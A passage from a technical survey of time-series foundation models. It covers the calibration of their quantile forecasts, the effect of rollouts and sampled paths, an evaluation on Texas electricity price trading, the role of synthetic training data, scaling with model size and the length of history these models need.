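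Forecasting from left to right brought no consistent gain, and working in several rounds helped mainly in some long-horizon or very uncertain cases. Shen and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models owe their success to training on many different contexts and don't need the rollout for it. Like the t0 test, their experiments compare forecasting methods after the network has learned to predict far ahead. The TiRex network that lost 14% without masking had never learned to do so. Together, the experiments suggest that training on distant targets matters more than whether a few large blocks are fed back, but none of them rolls out a network trained on distant targets one patch at a time over thousands of steps.

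## Whether the stated uncertainty can be trusted

Users often care as much about the range around a forecast as about its accuracy. If a grid operator reads that demand has a 90% probability of staying below 7.2 gigawatts, they need to know whether such forecasts come true nine times in ten. For the better models, they roughly do over short horizons, but the ranges become less reliable in long rollouts and at extreme probabilities.

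### Coverage and sharpness

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall below a predicted quantile, or between two of them. A model is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated probabilities. For example, 80% of outcomes should fall between its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, a range called the 80% interval. *Sharpness* is how narrow the predicted ranges are, and it depends only on the forecasts.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose electricity demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 5 gigawatts during the twelve hours of night, and anywhere from 6 to 7 during the twelve hours of day. A forecast that spreads half its probability evenly over each range at every hour is calibrated over the whole day, but it doesn't distinguish night from day.

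| Forecaster | 80% interval at night | 80% interval by day | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the time of day | 4.2 to 6.8 | 4.2 to 6.8 | 80% | 2.6 |
| Uses the time of day | 4.1 to 4.9 | 6.1 to 6.9 | 80% | 0.8 |

The first forecaster gives the same range every hour, which can't help anyone decide when to start a power station. It is also calibrated only when day and night are averaged together. Demand exceeds its 0.9 quantile, 6.8, in one daytime hour out of five and never at night, or one hour in ten overall.

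The CRPS and the pinball loss reward calibration and sharpness together. A good score on either therefore doesn't establish that a model is calibrated.

### Five models on six datasets

Coen Adler and colleagues measured calibration separately in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and the encoder YingLong) with forecasts of 64 steps. Their main measure is the probabilistic calibration error, or PCE:

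$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{q \in \{0.1, \dots, 0.9\}} \left| q - c_q \right| ,$$

where $c_q$ is the share of outcomes below the predicted $q$-quantile. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible value. A second measure, the centered calibration error, keeps the direction of the miss. It is the stated coverage minus the actual coverage, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, so a positive value means that the model is overconfident. A third, the scaled interval width, measures sharpness by dividing the width of each interval by the range that holds the same share of the series' own values.

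The table gives the PCE of the foundation models and of two baselines, ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second or so | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
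| New York crime reports, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patent filings, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

On five of the six datasets, the foundation models' quantiles were off by only a few percentage points on average. Their intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide, unlike the confidence of many image and text models. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because the training loss already rewards good quantiles. Every model did badly on the patent data, where the 64 monthly steps covered more than five years and the forecasts themselves were poor.

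The comparison with ARIMA is less informative than it looks. As a control, the researchers ran all the models on random noise, where ARIMA should be almost perfectly calibrated, but its intervals were twice as wide as they should have been. That suggests a fault in how the software computed ARIMA's quantiles rather than a weakness of ARIMA, and the same fault may have affected the results on the real datasets.

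A separate measure of calibration is useful because the model with the lowest pinball loss is not always the best calibrated. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest pinball loss of the seven models, but its PCE was 0.141, compared with 0.031 for TiRex.

Adler and colleagues also trained new output heads on top of each network. Quantile, Student-t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated, while normal heads gave ranges that were too wide. The output's form therefore matters little, as long as it is flexible enough.

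Calibration worsened slowly as the models forecast further ahead. On the review, sales and crime data, the foundation models' PCE was still around 0.05 or lower at 64 steps ahead.

### Rollouts make the ranges too narrow

For longer forecasts of 256 steps, the team varied how many steps Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 predicted in each round and what was fed back to the models, including one path per quantile and 100 randomly sampled paths.

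All the rollouts were overconfident, and shorter rounds made them more so. With one path per quantile and rounds of 16 or 32 steps, the centered calibration error was often above 0.15, meaning that intervals that should have held 50% of outcomes on average held less than 35%. Sampled paths were generally better calibrated at the same round length. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast 256 steps without feeding anything back, tended to be better calibrated than the rollouts and were not clearly too confident or too cautious.

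The same networks became more overconfident as the number of rounds rose, which is fairly direct evidence that feedback does harm. This fits the AR(1) example, in which three quantile paths recovered only about half of the width lost by feeding back the median. Such a loss can recur in every round, so a rollout may damage the stated uncertainty more than it damages the central forecast.

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found a larger failure in vehicle counts recorded every second at a road junction in Romania. The 80% intervals from TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead. Over a horizon of 1,800 seconds, 93% of outcomes fell outside TimesFM's intervals and 76% fell outside Moirai 2.0's, instead of 20%. Toto 1.0, which samples its paths, missed its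 target by 7 percentage points at that horizon, and TiRex and Chronos-2 missed theirs by less than 6.

Michael and colleagues credit Toto's heavy-tailed output distribution, though its sampled paths could equally be the reason. The exact percentages mean little because the recording lasted only two hours, and their way of cutting it into windows left room for just two forecasts of 1,800 seconds. The ordering is more credible because TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 also became overconfident at long horizons on a stock index, where TiRex and Chronos-2 held up best.

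### Errors that cancel in the average

A model whose ranges are too wide for the next hour and too narrow for next week can look well calibrated overall. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures this effect in 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. The PCE was 40% higher when computed separately for each forecast step and then averaged than when computed over all steps pooled together.

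Errors in high and low forecasts also cancel out in the average. A small version of Moirai and a small version of the first Chronos both looked well calibrated on average. But when Moirai predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, instead of the expected 10%, so many of the peaks never came. When Chronos predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of speeds were above its 0.9 quantile, where 10% were also expected. Sundial, a model that samples whole forecasts, was poorly calibrated even on average, and its 80% interval covered 40% of outcomes.

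Users can partly correct a model's stated uncertainty without retraining by comparing its past forecasts with what happened and relabeling its quantiles. If 90% of outcomes fell below the model's 0.95 quantile, for example, they report that quantile as the 0.9 quantile from then on. Chronos-2's 90% interval covered 77% of outcomes on daily Seattle traffic, and relabeling based on the earliest forecasts raised this to 91% on the later ones. Across all models, the method cut the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step error by only 19%. A single relabeling shifts every forecast in the same direction, so it can't correct a model that is too confident in some situations and too cautious in others.

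Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, sets interval widths from the size of past errors. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the main difficulty as maintaining coverage when the series' behavior changes, which makes past errors a poor guide.

### The one-in-a-hundred outcome

Meyer and colleagues checked the calibration of t0-alpha, the smaller of their two released models, on all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. Its 80% interval covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% interval 47.8%, so both were slightly too narrow. Exactly half of the outcomes fell below its median. No quantile between 0.1 and 0.9 was off by more than 1.4 percentage points.

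However, only 89.3% of outcomes fell below the requested 0.99 quantile, so a retailer who stocked to that level would run short about one time in nine instead of one time in a hundred. This happens because t0-alpha predicts five quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and for any level outside that range the released software returns the nearest one. A request for the 0.99 quantile therefore returns the 0.9 quantile. Likewise, a request for the 0.01 quantile returns the 0.1 quantile, and 10.9% of outcomes fell below it.

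The correction extends the forecast with an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles on each side. For levels $q$ above 0.9, this gives

$$\hat y^{\,q} = \hat y^{\,0.9} + \left( \hat y^{\,0.9} - \hat y^{\,0.75} \right) \frac{\ln\left( 0.1 / (1-q) \right)}{\ln\left( 0.25 / 0.1 \right)} .$$

If the 0.75 quantile of demand is 7.0 gigawatts and the 0.9 quantile is 7.2, the 0.99 quantile becomes $7.2 + 0.2 \times 2.51 \approx 7.7$. The formula requires no retraining because it uses only numbers that the model already produces. With the formula, 98.4% of outcomes fell below the 0.99 quantile and 1.6% below the 0.01 quantile. The pinball loss at these two levels fell by a little under half.

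Chronos-2 learned to predict extreme quantiles in training, and Toto 1.0 estimates them from its samples. TiRex predicts nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and, like t0-alpha, returns the nearest predicted quantile for more extreme levels. Meyer and colleagues compared these models on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks. The first four columns give the share of outcomes below each requested quantile.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Inside the 80% interval |
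|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 9.1% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.8% | 3.8% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 79.8% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.9% | 7.2% | 94.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TiRex | 9.9% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 78.3% |

Chronos-2 places the extremes well, but its middle range is too narrow. Toto 1.0 does well on both, though sampling took about two hours on these 12 tasks. The exponential tails gave nearly the same coverage and required almost no extra computation. t0-beta, the larger model in the t0 family, predicts 21 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, so it doesn't need the correction.

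The usual nine-level CRPS cannot detect this fault, which users may encounter at ordinary levels. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out that a 95% interval needs the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, and a model with only the nine levels has neither.

### The total and the peak of a week

Even perfect quantiles for every step can't answer some questions about several steps together. Suppose a forecast gives electricity demand on each of the next seven days a normal distribution with a mean of 100 gigawatt-hours and a standard deviation of 10. An electricity company has bought enough fuel for 750 gigawatt-hours and wants to know the chance that the week will need more, and how high demand might be on the highest day.

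The answers depend on whether days with high values occur together. The table gives two extreme cases, both of which agree exactly with the seven daily forecasts.

| How the days are related | 0.9 quantile of the weekly total | Chance of exceeding 750 | 0.9 quantile of the highest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 734 | 3% | 122 |
| Perfectly dependent, so one high day means a high week | 790 | 24% | 113 |

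If the days are independent, high and low days partly cancel in the weekly total, but there are seven separate chances of an extreme day, whereas perfectly dependent days don't cancel at all and give only one chance of an extreme week. Real demand lies in between. If the correlation between neighboring days is 0.8 and shrinks by a fifth with each further day, the 0.9 quantile of the total is 772. Adding up the seven daily 0.9 quantiles gives 790, which is right only for perfect dependence.

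The daily distributions are called *marginal* forecasts, and a distribution over whole weeks is a *joint* forecast. By a theorem of Abe Sklar from 1959, any joint distribution $F$ splits into the two ingredients of this example:

$$F(y_1, \dots, y_H) = C\left( F_1(y_1), \dots, F_H(y_H) \right) .$$

The $F_h$ are the marginal distributions, and $C$, the *copula*, describes how the steps move together. Different copulas can go with the same marginals. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that even perfect marginal forecasts can't determine the probability of an event that depends on several steps, such as a total, a peak or the first time a machine's vibration crosses a safety limit. TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, Toto 2.0 and t0 all produce marginal quantiles.

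### What sampled paths offer and cost

The company could answer all of these questions directly from sampled paths. With 1,000 simulated weeks, it would add up the days in each week and count how many totals exceed 750. Taking the highest day of each week instead would give the distribution of the peak. Paths are also easy to convert into quantiles, but converting quantiles into paths requires an assumption about how the days depend on one another (the copula).

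Sampling $N$ paths over $H$ steps, one step at a time, takes $N \times H$ predictions. Drawing each step independently from its marginal distribution takes only one run of the model, but the paths are jagged and the weekly total is the one in the first row of the table.

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, proposed a shortcut that also needs only one run:

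1. Run the model once to get quantiles for every step.
2. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between neighboring values in the observed series.
3. Draw a list of $H$ normally distributed numbers in which the correlation between entries $i$ and $j$ is $\rho^{|i-j|}$.
4. Convert each number to a probability level, and read off the model's quantile at that level.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 gives as many paths as the user wants with almost no extra computation. On 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, this was 3.7 times as fast as step-by-step sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM. The paths reproduced the relations between steps about as well as step-by-step sampling did, or better. The forecasts for individual steps were also more accurate, especially towards the end of the 14-day horizon. Baron and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes that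 grow when the model feeds its samples back. Since both methods used the same networks, this is further evidence that feedback reduces accuracy when a model predicts one step at a time.

*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the copula's contribution by keeping the set of sampled values at every step fixed and changing only which values belonged to the same path. The tests used Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks. Compared with independent draws, correlated paths improved a score for the differences between pairs of steps by about 20%, but improved a score for the whole path by less than 3%. Assuming strong correlation, without estimating it from the history, gave much of the 20% improvement. The method relies on past correlation continuing, which may not happen when a series starts to behave differently.

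A network can also learn to generate whole paths. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one that turns random noise into a complete forecast in one or two runs. The smaller version produces 32 paths in 52 milliseconds on an Nvidia L4 graphics processor. The larger version had the highest score on the paper's own benchmark, which tests properties of paths such as the total, the maximum and the first crossing of a threshold. It scored 0.5458, against 0.5446 for TimesFM-3 with paths from the copula shortcut, but the difference is not statistically significant. The gap was largest when the context had only 64 steps, which leave little history for estimating the correlation. TimesFM-3 was better at forecasting individual steps. For now, a good quantile model with a simple copula is about as useful as a dedicated path generator on most series.

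A small number of sampled paths is enough to estimate a median, but not the chance of rare events. With 32 paths, each path is about 3% of the total, so the estimated 0.99 quantile is essentially the highest path.

### Texas electricity prices

Macrocosm, a company that builds simulations of the US power grid, tested several models on hourly real-time electricity prices in four Texas price zones from January 2024 to May 2026. Meyer and colleagues include this independent evaluation in their paper. At 9 a.m. each day, the models forecast the price for every hour of the following day, using 21 covariates available at that time on demand, wind and solar generation, outages and weather. The baseline repeated the prices of the latest complete day.

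Macrocosm then simulated trading. Texas has day-ahead and real-time power markets. A trader who sells power a day ahead and buys it back in real time profits if the real-time price is lower, and a trader who does the opposite profits if it is higher. The simulated trades depended on the gap between a model's forecast and the day-ahead price. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average daily profit divided by its standard deviation, scaled to a year. Errors are in dollars per megawatt-hour.

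| Model | Mean absolute error | CRPS | Coverage of the 80% interval | Profit, million dollars | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 13.78 | 10.94 | 82% | 16.42 | 1.47 |
| t0-alpha | 14.55 | 11.50 | 74% | 15.00 | 1.34 |
| t0-beta | 14.46 | 11.37 | 75% | 14.94 | 1.29 |
| Latest day's prices | 23.57 | – | – | 14.11 | 1.27 |
| Chronos-2 | 13.90 | 11.11 | 75% | 14.62 | 1.25 |
| TiRex-2 | 15.22 | 12.08 | 76% | 11.21 | 0.97 |
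| TimesFM-2.5 | 16.76 | 13.26 | 81% | 11.53 | 0.97 |
| Always sell a day ahead | – | – | – | 11.82 | 0.96 |

Every pretrained model forecast prices far better than the baseline, and the two t0 models cut its error by 38%. Their 80% intervals were less reliable, covering 74% and 75% of prices, compared with t0-alpha's 78.4% on GIFT-Eval. The intervals contained some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes. An 80% interval should miss one hour in five, so a missed spike is not itself a fault, but these intervals missed about one in four. TimesFM-2.5 had nearly perfect coverage but the worst CRPS of the pretrained models, which is possible because coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are or how far prices fall outside them.

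Profit was only loosely related to accuracy. TimesFM-3 ranked first in both, but the crude baseline had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than Chronos-2 despite a 70% larger error. TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 earned less than the rule that always sold a day ahead without a forecast.

One reason is that a trade makes money when the forecast and the real-time price fall on the same side of the day-ahead price, even if the forecast is far off. Suppose the day-ahead price is 40 dollars and the real-time price is 41. A forecast of 39 is only 2 dollars off, but it leads the trader to sell at 40 and buy back at 41, a loss. A forecast of 70 is 29 dollars off, but it leads the trader to buy at 40 and sell at 41, a profit. Day-ahead prices also tended to be higher than real-time prices in this period, which is why always selling made money, and a model could earn part of its profit from that difference.

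The trading results are also much noisier than the forecast errors. Macrocosm tried five trading rules over the same 29 months and reported the best one for each model, which inflates every model's result. It also assumed that the trades, 100 megawatts per zone, did not move the market. Over 29 months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly 0.65, more than the difference between the best and worst rows. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise because they traded on the same days, but the gap between 1.25 and 1.34 is still too small to rank them.

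## What drives accuracy

Models that learned from masked patches and forecast in a single pass still differ in accuracy. On the Texas prices, TiRex-2's average error was 10% larger than TimesFM-3's. Such gaps can come from the training data, network size, or the history and covariates a model receives when it forecasts.

### What the training corpora hold

Public time series are scarce compared with public text. Many models train on the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection, which has 89 datasets from fields such as energy, transport, sales and healthcare. For t0-alpha, Meyer and colleagues dropped the two large climate collections because they were too uniform, and one cryptocurrency series because it was too erratic. That left about 3 million real series with 25 billion values. Companies can add their own measurements. About three quarters of the 2.36 trillion values used to train Toto 1.0 were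 metrics from Datadog's platform, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026).

To get more data, model builders add synthetic series, which a program generates from mathematical rules. Figures collected in *Timestral* and the models' own papers show that the synthetic share has mostly grown.

| Model | Released | Synthetic share of training |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | October 2023 | 20% |
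| Chronos | March 2024 | 10% |
| TiRex | 2025 | about a third |
| Toto 2.0 | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| t0-alpha | September 2026 | 49% at first, 66% by the end |
| HART | October 2026 | about half |
| Timestral | October 2026 | all of pretraining |

The shares are only roughly comparable because some are shares of series and others are shares of data points. In the table, blends of real series count as real data for t0-alpha. Timestral uses real data only in a much shorter second phase, which mixes real and synthetic series and lengthens the context from 8,192 to 32,768 steps.

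### How a program makes up a series

The most common recipe is the Gaussian process, which starts from a rule for how strongly values at different times resemble each other. At Meta, Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, generated their series in four steps:

1. Pick one of ten kernels, which are formulas for the correlation between two time steps.
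2. Draw the kernel's settings at random, such as a period between 8 and 64 steps.
3. Draw a starting level and, for half of the series, a straight-line trend.
4. Draw the whole series at once from the normal distribution with these correlations, including some noise.

One of the kernels produces a cycle that changes slowly. It gives two values $d$ steps apart the correlation

$$k(d) = \exp\left( -\frac{2 \sin^2(\pi d / p)}{\ell^2} \right) \exp\left( -\frac{d^2}{2 L^2} \right) ,$$

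where $p$ is the period, $\ell$ sets how smooth the cycle is and $L$ sets how long its shape lasts. With $p = 24$, $\ell = 1$ and $L = 50$, values a day apart have a correlation of 0.89, values half a day apart 0.13, and values a week apart almost none. A series drawn from this kernel has a clear daily rhythm whose shape is different by the following week.

Other generators cover what Gaussian processes do badly.

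| Generator | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Random process that returns to an average, with occasional switches | a price that hovers around one level, then around another |
| Fixed shape plus noise | steps, spikes and sawtooth waves |
| Causal graph | several series in which some drive others, as temperature drives demand |
| Weighted average of real series | a blend of, say, a sales series and a traffic series |

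The program that generates synthetic data can also compute the correct forecast. A real series has only one future, so if a predicted 0.9 quantile is at the true 0.8 quantile, training pushes it up by 0.9 in one example out of five and down by 0.1 in the other four. Biswas and El Karoui instead compute the exact distribution of each future value and apply the average push, 0.1 upward, every time. This removes the noise from individual outcomes without changing the training target.

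In one experiment, networks of the same five sizes as Toto 2.0 were trained on Gaussian-process series with masked patches. With the exact distributions, the networks reached the final loss of ordinary training with 38 to 46% less computation. With teacher forcing, the reduction was only 16 to 25%, probably because that loss already averages over every position in the series. The test series came from the same generator as the training series, so the experiment measured how fast the networks learned but not how accurate they would be on real data.

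### The training data as a prior

*Timestral* gives a useful account of why the mix of training series matters. Let $f$ be the unknown process behind a series. The ideal forecast averages over all processes that could have produced the context:

$$p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{1:T})\, df .$$

The weight $p(f \mid y_{1:T})$ depends on how well $f$ fits the context and on how common $f$ was in the training data. In Bayesian terms, the training data determine the prior. A trained network approximates the resulting forecast in one run, without fitting a model to each new series.

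When the context doesn't show whether jumps last, a model's forecast depends on how often they lasted in its training data. Suppose demand stays near 6 gigawatts throughout the context until it jumps to 8 in the last hour. In some training series such a jump lasts, and in others demand returns to its old level an hour later. A model trained on equal numbers of each should give 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, so its 0.25 quantile for the next hour is 6. If jumps lasted in nine tenths of the training series, the 0.25 quantile is 8. If the context also contained an earlier jump that lasted, both models would give 8 a higher probability.

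The same reasoning applies to the width of the forecast ranges. Too much unpredictable variation in the training data widens the ranges even for regular series, and too little makes them too narrow.

Accuracy suffers most when the prior omits a process entirely. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu et al., 2026) trained a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees on synthetic series and tested them on M4 data at five sampling frequencies. Both failed on the hourly series, however long the history. The synthetic corpus contained no daily cycles, and adding them cut the two models' errors by 43 to 63%.

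At the other frequencies, the value of the synthetic prior depended on how much real history there was. With a few dozen observations, the pretrained network had up to 34% lower error than the same network trained from scratch on the real series. With the full history, the network trained from scratch had lower error at every frequency, as expected, since a prior matters less as evidence builds up. Both models were small, though, and a classical method beat them in nine of ten settings.

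### Which synthetic series, and how many

Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) compared generators most directly in *Mix, Don't Pick*. They trained small versions of Chronos and Moirai from scratch on a million windows of 1,024 steps from one generator at a time, then tested them on the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. The worst generator gave 1.6 times the CRPS of the best for Moirai and 2.1 times for Chronos. Series simulated from exponential smoothing models were the second-best corpus for Moirai and the worst for Chronos, so a ranking found with one network may not hold for another. An equal mixture of all eleven generators matched the best single generator for Moirai (0.735 against 0.734) and beat it for Chronos (0.906 against 0.936).

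They then replaced part of that mixture with real series from the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection. The table shows the CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast, averaged over three training runs.

| Real share of the windows | Moirai, small | Chronos, mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 75% | 0.685 | 0.794 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| 0% | 0.733 | 0.899 |

Chronos needed some real data, but the amount made little difference. Moirai did best when a quarter of the data was synthetic, 17% better than with real data alone. Its results did not change smoothly with the share of real data, since 25% real data did worse than none. The three runs in each cell used the same corpus, so the differences between them, about 0.015, do not include the variation from drawing different series. The real windows also had to be at least 1,024 steps long, which rules out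 nearly all monthly and yearly data and may have made the synthetic series look more useful than they would alongside a fuller real corpus. A million windows hold about a billion values, one five-thousandth of what the largest Toto 2.0 models were trained on.

Khwaja and colleagues chose the mix of training data for Toto 2.0 by automated search. They trained many copies of a 10-million-parameter model for 30,000 steps each, with different proportions of five data sources, any of which could be zero, and scored them on GIFT-Eval's validation data. The best mix was 57.5% synthetic series and 42.5% Datadog telemetry, such as processor load and error rates, with no public data. The search also shifted the telemetry towards less frequent readings. Metrics recorded every 10 seconds fell from 78.5% of the telemetry in Toto 1.0 to 47.1% in Toto 2.0, and those recorded at intervals of five minutes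 or longer rose from 5% to 35%.

In the search, a large private collection of telemetry plus synthetic series made the public collections redundant, at least for a small model with a short training run. Telemetry is real data, so this result does not show that real data is unnecessary. The search also capped the smaller sources to avoid repeating them too often, and Khwaja and colleagues did not rerun it at full size. Public data still influenced the result, because they used GIFT-Eval's validation data to pick the winner.

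When Khwaja and colleagues later fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps, the mix was very different, with 45% public pretraining data, 15% from the training portions of GIFT-Eval's own test datasets, and only 10% synthetic data. They call the two mixes unintuitive and say they found them by trial and error. Timestral also trains on synthetic series first and real ones late. A reasonable explanation is that the synthetic phase gives the model a wide prior, which the real data then narrows to processes that actually occur. The evidence that synthetic data can provide most of a model's accuracy comes mainly from Chronos-2. *Timestral* reports that a Chronos-2 variant trained without any real data was only slightly worse than the full model.

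### Scaling one recipe from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters

Testing whether larger models forecast better is hard because a large network with badly chosen training settings can forecast worse than a small one with good settings. The best learning rate can shift tenfold as a network gets wider. To address this, Khwaja and colleagues used u-μP, which rescales the weights and their updates so that the best learning rate stays the same at every width. They tuned the settings only on the 10-million-parameter model and used them for all five sizes of Toto 2.0.

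The table gives the results on four benchmarks. BOOM is Datadog's own collection of server metrics, and its figure is the model's average rank among the models compared. The figures for the other three come from Meyer and colleagues. fev-bench has 100 tasks, 42 of them with covariates. Its skill score is the percentage by which a model's loss falls below that of the seasonal naive forecast.

| Parameters | BOOM, rank (lower is better) | GIFT-Eval, CRPS (lower is better) | TIME, CRPS (lower is better) | fev-bench, skill (higher is better) |
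|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 7.17 | – | – | 40.7 |
| 22 million | 5.53 | 0.496 | 0.562 | 42.9 |
| 313 million | 4.26 | 0.481 | 0.542 | 44.2 |
| 1 billion | 3.96 | 0.478 | 0.545 | 44.4 |
| 2.5 billion | 3.88 | 0.476 | 0.539 | 44.4 |

Khwaja and colleagues describe Toto 2.0 as the first forecasting family that reliably improves with size. The table mostly supports this, but the gains become small. Going from 22 to 313 million parameters lowered the GIFT-Eval score by 3%, and the next eightfold increase lowered it by 1%. On TIME, the 313-million model did slightly better than the 1-billion one. The three large models also trained for 50% more steps than the two small ones, which had stopped improving, so the gains reflect both size and training time. Size mattered most in the very long forecasts of sine waves described earlier, which the benchmarks barely test.

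### A scaling law

In October 2026, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tried to put size, context and horizon into one formula. They ran 21 released models on 23 GIFT-Eval datasets with contexts from 128 to 8,192 steps. Let $R$ be the model's MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, $N$ the number of parameters in millions, $L$ the context length and $H$ the horizon. With natural logarithms, the fitted law is

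$$\log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 \log H - 0.362 \log L - 0.00185 \log N \log L + 0.0222\, (\log L)^2 .$$

Because of the term with both $N$ and $L$, a larger model reduces the error more when the context is long. By the formula, ten times as many parameters lower the error by 2.6% with 512 steps of context, 3.2% with 2,048 and 3.8% with 8,192. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 steps also lowers the error by about 3%, and takes the user almost no effort if the data exist. A horizon ten times as long raises the error relative to the seasonal naive forecast by about 10%, whatever the size of the model.

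Dai and colleagues rightly estimated the effect of size from comparisons within four model families. They also refitted the law without any Toto 2.0 model and used it to predict how Toto 2.0's error falls with size. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with 2,048 steps of context and 1.5% with 4,096. That is decent but less striking than it sounds, because under the law, error falls by only 9% between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Even predicting the same well-chosen error for every size would be off by about 3%.

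For a single combination of model, context and horizon, the formula is typically off by 10%. A version that ignores model size is also off by 10% on the same data, and by 11.8% on the held-out Toto models, compared with 11.5% for the full formula. These differences are within the noise. Size does have an effect, since the estimate of the size term stays above zero when the researchers resample the datasets, but the effect is small compared with that of everything the formula leaves out, including training data.

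### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Parameter count predicts little about accuracy across model families. TimesFM-3, with 331 million parameters, scores 0.456 on GIFT-Eval (lower is better), against 0.476 for the largest Toto 2.0. Meyer and colleagues report that two other large models also trail TimesFM-3. Timer-S1, with 8.3 billion parameters, scores 0.485, and Xihe-max, with 1.5 billion, scores 0.491. Timestral, with 28 million parameters, beats the 2.5-billion-parameter Toto 2.0 on both measures of GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. Total parameter counts are also hard to compare, because Timer-S1 uses only 750 million of its parameters for any one token.

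TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 differ in training data, output layers, context length and tuning as well as in size, so these comparisons can't show that size doesn't help, or which difference made the smaller model win. A TimesFM-3 with 2.5 billion parameters might be better still. On fev-bench, Timestral beats Toto 2.0 partly because it can read known future covariates, which Toto 2.0 can't. Larger versions of Timestral are more accurate than smaller ones, though going from 123 to 209 million parameters lowers the GIFT-Eval MASE by only about 0.2%.

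Studies of small models sometimes find that larger versions do worse. In *TailDART* (2026), which covers financial series, validation loss improved up to 2.6 million parameters and was much worse at 10 million. The paper warns that the larger models may have done worse only because they were less well tuned, the problem that u-μP is meant to remove. In *Olivia* (2026), the smallest of three versions, with 5.1 million parameters, usually matched or beat the others. But each larger version also had a longer context, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of context length.

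### How much history a model needs

A longer context gives the model more evidence about which process generated the series. Identifying the process can take far more history than forecasting from it once it is known. If the coefficient of an AR(1) series is known, only the latest value matters for the forecast, but a model has to estimate the coefficient from many earlier values.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a longer history improves forecasts, using series in which each value is either 0.3 or −0.3 times the previous one, plus noise. They picked cases where the last 96 values left it unclear which sign applied. TimesFM-2.5's error against the true expected value fell from 0.32 with those 96 values to 0.13 with 2,048, and Chronos-2 improved by about as much. When each value instead depended on the one eight steps earlier, Chronos-2's error fell only from 0.34 to 0.26. A statistical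 test that is given everything about the process except the sign identifies the sign correctly almost every time from 512 values, even with a weaker dependence. The models' task is harder because they aren't told what kind of process generated the series, but they clearly leave some of the evidence unused.

On real data, the gains from more context fade at around 4,000 steps. Across eight models and 12 datasets with enough history, increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 steps cut the error by 3.5% on average, and increasing it to 4,096 cut the error by a further 1.3%. Longer contexts made forecasts very slightly worse. The paper's formula puts the turning point at about 3,800 steps for a model with 10 million parameters and 4,600 for one with a billion.

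Meyer and colleagues tested t0-alpha on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks, giving it only the most recent 64 to 8,192 values of each series. With 1,024 values, its CRPS was within 5% of the full-context result. With 64 values, its forecasts were 42% worse for hourly series but only 3.7% worse for daily and less frequent series. Sixty-four hours covers fewer than three daily cycles, while 64 days covers nine weekly cycles. The model therefore needs to see a certain number of cycles, which can take many values when the cycles are long. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* shows series where a model with 2,048 steps of context misses a repeating pattern that models with longer contexts can detect.

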